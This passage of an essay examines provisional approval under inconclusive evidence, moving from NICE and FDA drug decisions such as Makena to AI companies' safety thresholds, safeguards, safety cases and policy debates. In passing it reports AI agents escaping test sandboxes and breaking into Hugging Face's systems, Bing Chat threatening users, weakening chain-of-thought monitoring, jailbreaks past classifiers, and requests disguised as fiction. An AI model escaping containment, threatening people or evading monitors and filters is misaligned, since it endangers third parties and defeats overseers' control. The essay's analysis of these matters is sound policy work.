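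The last row allows approval of a treatment with a negative expected effect, because some evidence comes only from wide use, such as evidence about rare side effects or how much doctors improve with practice. If two years of general use would lose 50 years of healthy life but produce evidence worth 200 years to later patients, approval with research is the better choice. In medicine, a negative net health effect often means that a treatment helps its own patients but costs too much, so approving it does not necessarily mean giving people something likely to injure them.

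A price cut can also change the outcome, because it raises the benefit of early access and usually lowers the value of further evidence. But if a treatment might be useless or dangerous, Claxton and colleagues would consider restricting it to research even if it were free.

### What NICE did in practice

NICE used the two middle outcomes before anyone had written down this procedure. Longworth, Youn and colleagues (2013), in *When does NICE recommend the use of health technologies*, found them in 29 of its final decisions up to January 2010. "Only in research" accounted for 86% of these, and in about two-thirds of them NICE asked for better evidence of how well a treatment worked compared with the alternatives.

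*Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) describes the same decisions more fully. The 29 decisions came from 184 appraisals, or 16%. In 23 of the 25 "only in research" cases, NICE did not consider the treatment cost-effective. Some of these decisions came close to what people in the field call a "polite no". For example, NICE said that doctors should use the drug infliximab for severe flare-ups of ulcerative colitis only in clinical trials, but it did not describe a trial that would settle the matter.

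The two exceptions were a new way of preparing cervical screening samples and computer programs that deliver psychological therapy. NICE thought both were probably cost-effective but asked for pilot projects first. Both would have required new equipment or staff training, so the decisions fit the rule about unrecoverable costs. However, NICE did not quantify these costs in any of the appraisals.

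NICE later reviewed ten of the 29 decisions. New evidence had arrived in seven cases, and in four of those NICE recommended the treatment for routine use. Seven out of ten probably overstates how often the policy led to new evidence, because NICE sometimes postponed a review when the research was not ready. Nobody knows how much of the research would have happened without the policy. In one of the three cases without new evidence, NICE lifted the restriction, partly because few patients still needed the drug for that purpose.

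NICE's draft decision on the cancer drug bortezomib allowed its use only in clinical studies. NICE then learned that nobody was planning any, so it rejected the drug outright, which was more honest than offering access through a study that did not exist. It later approved the drug when the maker offered a better price.

NICE used the middle outcomes less over time, not at all in 2007 and only once in 2009. This may be partly because it had no good way to enforce approval with research. According to Claxton and colleagues, withdrawing a treatment only because its maker had not done a study was neither ethically acceptable nor a credible threat. NICE has since returned to the idea for devices and software. *Early health technology assessment* describes a pilot scheme, begun in 2022, in which NICE checks that the research is feasible, then recommends promising products conditionally and publishes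 a plan for collecting the missing evidence.

### Makena

The United States has tried approval with research on a much larger scale. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease before it is proven to help patients live longer or feel better. The maker must show that the drug affects an earlier sign, such as tumour size, in a way that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a *confirmatory trial* to check for that benefit. According to the agency's *Project Confirm* page, cancer patients gained access to life-saving drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier. Earlier access did not benefit patients whose drugs turned out not to work.

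The best-documented failure is Makena, a weekly hormone injection for women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because, in one trial, fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown that their babies were healthier, and it was not designed to. The FDA therefore required a second trial, which enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first. The second trial found no significant benefit for the babies and no significant reduction in early births (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report*).

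The FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw Makena in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the agency withdrew the drug in April 2023, more than 12 years after approving it. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before had to force a drug with accelerated approval off the market, because other companies had given in once the agency made its intentions clear.

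Makena lost its approval because the law allowed withdrawal if the second trial *failed to verify* a benefit. Several of the 15 voting advisers at the hearing said the trial had not proved the drug useless, and one thought the evidence was back to "square zero". But the maker still had the burden of proof 12 years after the drug's approval. If the FDA had needed to prove that Makena did not work, the drug would probably have stayed on sale after the same trial.

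The company, Covis, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, so there were too few early births for an effect to show. This can happen, as it did in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. But one adviser replied that even when a trial has too little power, its results should still favor the drug if it works, and these did not. A drug that works won't always produce favorable results in such a trial, so the reply isn't conclusive. However, the FDA had also looked for an effect in women at higher risk and found none. Covis found signs of one in a group of 87 women it picked out after the trial, which was a reason to run another trial but not much evidence that the drug worked.

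Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to higher-risk women during that new trial, and said this would make it easier to recruit them. Most of the advisers expected the opposite. The patients' representative said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than risk being assigned a placebo. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market. Witten agreed with them about recruitment but thought the decision should rest mainly on the drug's benefits and risks. The procedure from Claxton and colleagues, which takes both considerations into account, also leads to the conclusion that Makena should have been used only in research, because it had known side effects and no established benefit, and the trial could go ahead without the drug being approved.

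### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Makena's confirmatory trial was finished, but others are years overdue. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, counts 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

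Lateness looks more common in a study by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues. They examined 100 trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021, and 54 were late, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. The figures differ mainly because the inspector general counted only trials still unfinished, while Deshmukh's team also counted those that finished after the deadline. The median trial took 3.5 years from approval.

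A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Cooley's *FDORA changes to the FDA accelerated approval program* (2023) notes that failing to pursue the trial, or to report on time, is now an offence in its own right. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* says that a later Supreme Court ruling appears to leave fines to the courts, so the threat of them may be weak.

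Starting the trial early is probably the most useful part of the reform, because it deals with the recruitment problem directly. Under the draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial counts as under way only if it has enrolled its first participants and has a reasonable completion date, with a credible plan for meeting that date. If the FDA expects recruitment to become especially hard once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrolment before approval. It would make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that have to wait for an outbreak.

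The early signs are good. Citeline's *FDORA Effect* reports that of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory study under way or complete. Withdrawal can be faster too. The FDA approved Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in February 2021 and withdrew it three years later, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). But its confirmatory trial had found more deaths among patients who took it, so the decision was much easier than the one about Makena.

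A promise of later evidence can also tempt a regulator to accept too little evidence at the start. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three. The FDA had granted all three despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers. Two of the three drugs are no longer on the market.

### What a provisional decision needs

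The records of NICE and the FDA suggest four terms that a regulator should settle before anyone starts using the product.

The permission should name a study and state who will run it, who will pay for it and how many participants it needs. Permission "only in research" means little if there is no research to join, as with bortezomib. The study also has to remain possible once the permission takes effect, so it may need to recruit its participants first.

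Permission tied to further evidence should set a deadline, with earlier milestones so that any delay becomes visible before the deadline passes. The EU's provisional bans on hormone-treated beef lacked a deadline.

The permission should also state in advance which result would change the decision. Suppose the hypothetical AI company may keep selling its model unless a trial finds a statistically significant uplift. If the trial has 36% power, the company would keep its permission about 64% of the time even if the model were harmful. If the trial instead had to rule out an uplift of 15 percentage points, the company would have a reason to pay for a larger one. Assuming the model makes no difference and 10% of novices succeed without it, the chance of passing would rise from about 78% with 120 participants to about 94% with 200.

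Finally, the decision should specify what happens to the permission if the company never completes the study. Suppose that sales after the deadline are worth $10 million to the company, and that a $1.9 million study would settle the question, with a 14% chance of finding harm and ending those sales. If the permission continues without the study, running it costs the company $1.9 million plus an expected $1.4 million in lost sales, or $3.3 million in all. If the permission expires without the study, running it preserves an expected $8.6 million of sales and leaves the company $6.7 million better off. The company therefore has a financial reason to run the study only if the permission expires without it.

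An expiry date works only if people believe the regulator will enforce it, and NICE had difficulty with this. Expiry is easier to enforce if the product reverts to restricted use instead of being withdrawn completely, because the people who most need it can keep it. The regulator might also allow one extension if the company has met its milestones and the delay was outside its control.

### An AI release

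The company could use the same procedure to decide who gets its model's biology features. Approval with research would mean general release with monitoring, a named trial and a review date. "Only in research" would mean staged access, where only approved laboratories and the trial's participants could use the features until the results are in. As before, general release brings in $10 million a year in sales, and causes $100 million of damage a year if the model doubles a novice's chance of success.

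The two specialists disagree on question 1. At a 9% chance of harm, general release has a net benefit of $1 million a year, and at 14% it has a net cost of $4 million. On question 2, few costs are unrecoverable if the model stays on the company's own servers, though customers may have built products around the features. On question 3, the better of the two studies considered earlier, with 80% power and a 20% false-alarm rate, is worth more than $4 million to either specialist before allowing for delay.

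On question 4, the trial could probably go ahead after a general release, because a novice who volunteers for a laboratory study has much less reason to insist on getting the product than a pregnant woman at risk does. The researchers would still have to stop people in the comparison group from using the model at home. On question 5, a rival may release a similar model within months. That would show what such models do in practice, but it would also make a restriction less effective.

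Questions 6 and 7 need figures. If the trial takes eight weeks and the company can change course immediately afterwards, the trial has these values over the first year, before subtracting its price of $1.9 million:

| Access during the trial | Value at a 9% chance of harm | Value at a 14% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| General release (approve with research) | $3.9 million | $3.1 million |
| Approved laboratories (only in research) | $3.8 million | $3.7 million |

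The trial is worth its cost in every case. The first specialist should narrowly prefer approval with research, and the second should prefer "only in research", but either would lose at most about $0.6 million by accepting the other's choice for eight weeks. If the trial never happened and the features stayed on general release all year, the second specialist would expect to lose $4 million. The two should therefore spend more effort agreeing on the deadline and the default than on who has access in the meantime.

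At a 9% chance of harm, there is about a 25% chance that the trial will raise an alarm and the company will have to withdraw the features. If that would cost customers more than about $600,000 in unrecoverable work, the first specialist should also prefer staged access. A safeguard can instead favor general release, much like a price cut for a drug. With the $1 million filter that prevents half the harm, general release during the trial becomes the better choice even at a 14% chance of harm.

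### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Approval with research makes no sense for published weights, because the company could no longer act on the trial's result. Suppose publication had the same yearly benefits and damage as general release, with a 9% chance of harm. Its expected effect would be positive on current evidence, but the company would do better by about $1.9 million in the first year, after paying for the trial, if it kept the weights private for eight weeks and published them only after a clean result. "Only in research" is therefore the right outcome, and the case for it is even stronger if the damage would continue for years.

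Patients in a drug trial can agree to take a chance on a treatment that may help them, but the victims of an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would not have agreed to the risk, and most would never have used the model. This makes it much harder to justify releasing a model that is probably harmful on balance in order to learn from its use. Releasing one might still be reasonable for a tutoring feature that only some schools could adopt, but not when the first visible sign of danger might be a catastrophe.

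NICE assesses a treatment for a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to answer the seven questions once for all of them. A company can partly solve this by setting different terms for different features, such as general release for writing and staged access for biology. More than half of NICE's final recommendations for research were similarly limited to particular groups of patients. Separate terms work only while the company can reliably keep the features apart, which it can't do if customers can get laboratory advice by presenting their request as fiction.

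Drugs also stay the same long enough to study, whereas an AI company may replace its model several times in the time a typical confirmatory trial takes. If a provisional permission covers only one version, the company can escape the conditions by releasing the next. The conditions and the original deadline should therefore apply to any successor that is at least as capable, until a study of that successor or a later model meets the agreed standard.

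## How AI companies act when tests cannot rule out danger

AI companies mostly set conditions like these for themselves, in safety policies that they can change. The policies define *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. After an inconclusive test, a company has to add safeguards if its rule is to add them unless tests show that the model is below the threshold. It doesn't have to if its rule is to wait until tests show that the model has reached the threshold.

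The hypothetical company's first trial neither showed an uplift nor ruled out the 15 percentage points that worried the company, so the two standards lead to opposite results. The table shows how often each standard would go wrong in a trial of that size, if 10% of novices succeed without the model:

| The company adds safeguards | A harmless model gets them anyway | A model with a 15-point uplift goes without |
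|---|---|---|
| Once the trial shows an uplift | 2.5% | about 40% |
| Unless the trial rules out a 15-point uplift | about 22% | 2.5% |

For a cheap filter, it is clearly better to follow the second standard and add safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out danger, because less evidence is needed to justify a cheap safeguard. But "cannot rule out" is undefined until someone specifies the level of confidence required. If the company used a 99.9% interval instead of a 95% one, it would put safeguards on about 70% of harmless models.

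### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the second standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had needed only ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. A model needed ASL-3 if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that the policy also required ASL-3 for any model the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

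Anthropic had made part of the decision before it tested the model. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold that it did not need stronger safeguards, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger safeguards even if it could not show that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them.

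Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told the company that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tried. The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, also describes a trial in which people without weapons expertise had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. These results were hard to call reassuring, even though each group had just eight to ten people and someone with a good written plan is still far from having a weapon.

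Anthropic said that it was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3, and did not claim that the model had reached the threshold. It said that working this out takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. It did conclude that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

The most important new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic designed them mainly to resist *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's advisers thought most of the danger came from help with long, difficult processes, so the classifiers were not meant to hide single facts such as the formula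 for sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, searched past conversations for jailbreaks it had missed, and planned to fix them within days or weeks. Approved organizations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

More than 100 security measures protected the model's weights against criminals and other non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, a thief would then need a long time to copy them, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

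Anthropic could reverse the decision because the classifiers ran on its own servers. The company said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. But it did not say when it would decide or what test result would be enough. That made it a weak provisional decision, though leaving a filter on indefinitely does far less damage than indefinitely allowing use without one. The filter would block some harmless questions, and Anthropic would pay for some extra computing.

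Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that it still could not tell clearly whether the risk was low or high, either from its quick biology tests or from a long laboratory trial it had supported. The doubt faded because newer models were plainly more capable. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that one of them could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

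### ChatGPT Agent and Google's early warnings

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. A classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked those for dangerous content. OpenAI could also ban users who sought such help.

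The two companies therefore ended up with similar safeguards for similar reasons, but their written rules differed. Anthropic's policy specified how to handle a doubtful case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy models that "reach" the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's decision to treat a doubtful case as a definite one looks more like good judgment by that group than like applying a rule, and a future group could judge differently.

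Google DeepMind tries to avoid the problem by acting before a model gets close to a dangerous level of capability. Its policy defines "critical capability levels", and the company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold some way below each. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, so Google sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and Google released it with additional safeguards as a precaution.

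An early warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a company needs three months to build its safeguards, and the length of task its models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for computer security in February 2026. That task length would grow by about 56% while the company built the safeguards. The alert should therefore go off when models can complete tasks about 64% as long as those that would make the safeguards necessary, or earlier if progress might speed up.

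### The promise to pause

Safeguards like classifiers were manageable, but the original version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, also contained a much more demanding commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026.

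In its explanation, Anthropic put much of the blame on inconclusive tests. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act too. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking others to act. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some safeguards that stronger models would need were more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that defending model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

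Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained the change more bluntly, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

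Ambiguous test results are a good argument against an automatic pause. If a company must stop whenever it can't rule out danger, and the tests stay ambiguous for years, a harmless model could halt its work for years. A pause also costs far more than a filter, so it should require a higher probability of harm. But ambiguity doesn't justify giving up a pause when tests have shown the danger and no adequate safeguard exists. In that case, Anthropic's argument depends entirely on what its competitors would do.

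Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now doubt that any AI company's safety promises are worth much. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic replies that it preferred to admit the difficulty openly, before reaching the higher levels, rather than define the safeguards for those levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

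### The next biological threshold

By late 2026, the doubt about biology concerned a higher threshold. Anthropic now uses the label CB-1 for models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

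Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a release that used the same distinction between users that the hypothetical company considered. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

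Part of the evidence on CB-2 came from an exercise in which teams of specialists used the model on difficult research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

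Mowshowitz agrees that this model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but doubts that the same method would give warning of one that has. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, and he wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, which could suddenly make them much more dangerous.

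Both points are strong. If the time saved rose by the same proportion three more times, it would reach about 85 working days, and each increase could still pass as a modest improvement. A fixed limit would at least stop Anthropic from judging each model mainly against the previous one. It would help less with a sudden jump, because new software or a better way of using the model might supply the missing judgment months after the tests. Anthropic would then have to repeat the exercise on a model it had already released.

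Repeating it is slow, however. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the evidence on the previous version, found that the CB-2 judgment depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test MCNAIR could identify for that threshold dated from May 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's own higher threshold, Critical, first came into question in computer security. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new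 kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), while it was unclear whether Astra was Critical, the company paused some internal work on the model, isolated its test environments, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also monitored every task on which the model acted as an agent, and stopped any work that could not meet these conditions.

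There was good reason to worry about testing as well as release. In the preceding three weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times, and once broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. If a company waited for proof of danger before containing such a model, that proof might be a real attack.

The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that further evaluations had confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any of the company's models. Working with experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). AISI's network tests later supported the rating.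 OpenAI could settle the question much faster than Anthropic could in biology because a working attack on a computer is direct evidence and doesn't take months of laboratory work to produce.

OpenAI planned a broad release despite the rating, but Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking ability. The public version therefore depends on the safeguards working. One of these is monitoring the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would expand this monitoring. Yet InfoQ notes that the model's system card reported a substantial decline in how well such monitoring works. OpenAI had settled what the model could do, but it still had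 to show that the safeguards were good enough.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers do the same, using four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its model is incapable of causing the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, that the model would not cause harm even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged the model safe.

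For years companies relied on the argument that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but in several fields inconclusive tests mean they can no longer make it. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic in effect switched to arguing that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, whatever the model could do. The strength of safeguards may be easier to test than what a model can do.

Suppose the hypothetical company has to show that its biology features will do less than $5 million of expected damage a year. A 14% chance of $100 million in damage is an expected $14 million, so the safeguards must prevent at least 64% of it. If the specialists could not agree on any probability, the company could assume that the model is harmful and show that its safeguards prevent 95% of the damage. It would then not need to settle the dispute over the model's ability, but it would need good evidence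 about how often attackers get past its safeguards and how much damage they could do.

Akash Wasil and colleagues used the term *affirmative safety* in 2024 for a rule that would require developers of high-risk AI to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below limits the regulator sets. The evidence could cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. Adding safeguards when a test can't rule out danger would not be enough, because the company would also have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

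Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Google DeepMind's policy calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Anthropic's risk reports must explain how a model's abilities, the ways people might misuse it and its safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk.

The main objection to strictly requiring a safety case is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for some dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control, so the requirement could amount to an indefinite ban. People who want development to stop until it is safe may accept that result, but they should defend it as a ban.

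A safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, prepared a few years earlier, had failed to identify the danger. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. AI companies have strong financial reasons to assume the same about their own systems. One remedy is for a company to have a separate team challenge its safety case, and to publish that team's objections.

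### Criticisms and the companies' replies

The obvious weakness of all these judgments is that the company making them profits from the release and would bear only part of any harm. The companies reply that they are giving outsiders access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a scheme, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules for settling disputes and publishing findings.

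Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, though the company said in February that its models did not yet require such a review. Outside assessors can make it harder for a company to ignore bad news, but the company still has a conflict of interest when it makes the final decision, except where the law gives someone else a say.

Critics also complain that the thresholds are vague and that companies move them. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the policy generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the policy just as Astra approached the Critical threshold.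 Anthropic has also changed its policy often and, by its own list, issued three further versions within about three months of version 3.0.

Anthropic answers that preset thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, that the science of testing models is immature, and that it always meant the policy to change. This is partly reasonable, since a threshold written in 2023 could easily be a poor measure of danger in 2026. But a company can correct a bad threshold without changing the rule for the model it is about to release. It could finish that model's assessment under the old rule, explain any exception, and apply the new rule to the next one.

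Much of the evidence is private. Anthropic says that it withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, and it may also redact its risk reports for legal, commercial or privacy reasons. Its outside reviewers are supposed to see the reports with few or no redactions. Secrecy is much easier to defend for the steps in making a weapon than for the kind of information Mowshowitz asked for, such as the number of people in a trial, the size of the measured effect or the score that would have counted as dangerous.

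Competition penalizes caution most directly. Constantin put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's expanded monitoring at about 20%, which a less careful rival could avoid. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

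This argument has some force for misuse, because attackers may be able to switch to a rival's unprotected model. It has almost no force for containing a model during testing. If Astra had broken into another company's systems from an OpenAI laboratory, it would have done just as much damage no matter how careless OpenAI's rivals were.

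## What AI laws and bills require, and of whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own safety policies, which a company can't do with a law. Lawmakers who want to bind AI companies must first decide how much evidence of danger they need. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that Tokson supported, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The veto became part of a wider argument about "evidence-based AI policy".

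### Whether evidence has to come before rules

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. A ban on publishing model weights would probably qualify, since it could reshape the industry and outlast the reasons for it. They also wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. If a search engine gives an attacker the same help, restricting the AI model does not reduce that danger.

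Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding proof before making any rule can prevent anyone from gathering that proof. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could help someone sue them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, but nine successes alone cannot rule out a 28% chance of disaster on each flight.

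Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive rules* limit what developers may do with AI. *Process rules* require developers to test, report or disclose, without limiting what they may build or release. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

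They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', which would give each company a reason not to fall behind on safety. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

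The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Neither wants a sweeping ban based on thin evidence or objects to governments learning more. The article by Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended more disclosure by companies. The camps disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now.

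On that question Casper and colleagues have the better argument, but process rules can be more burdensome than they suggest. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent risk assessment could take months, and if a company must have one before release, the rule works as a temporary ban. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) combines the two kinds of rule. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data for later decisions, but according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer could not sell an advanced system until the system met the bill's safety criteria.

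A law may also require a test that does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules because its evaluations, audits and comparable transparency reports all rely on methods that nobody has developed. A legislature that required these immediately would get either meaningless certificates or a halt to releases. It could avoid both by first requiring companies to report the tests they already run, then making each test compulsory once evaluators can perform it.

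Process rules also need officials who can act on what they reveal. Otherwise, a report that a model is dangerous has no value for that release, though it may persuade legislators to pass a substantive rule later. Opponents call this path from process rules to substantive ones a slippery slope. Casper and colleagues reply that any later rule would come from people deciding in light of the evidence, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to mean.

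### Testing the comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation. They ask readers to guess the subjects of three quotations that are hard to tell apart. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

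The resemblance shows that an industry's call for more research deserves little weight. A tobacco company would have made the same call whether or not cigarettes caused cancer, so the call had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate of the danger. For the same reason, an AI company's call for more research is not evidence that AI is dangerous. The comparison also draws only on cases where the industry turned out to be wrong. The saccharin industry also asked for better evidence, and that evidence cleared saccharin.

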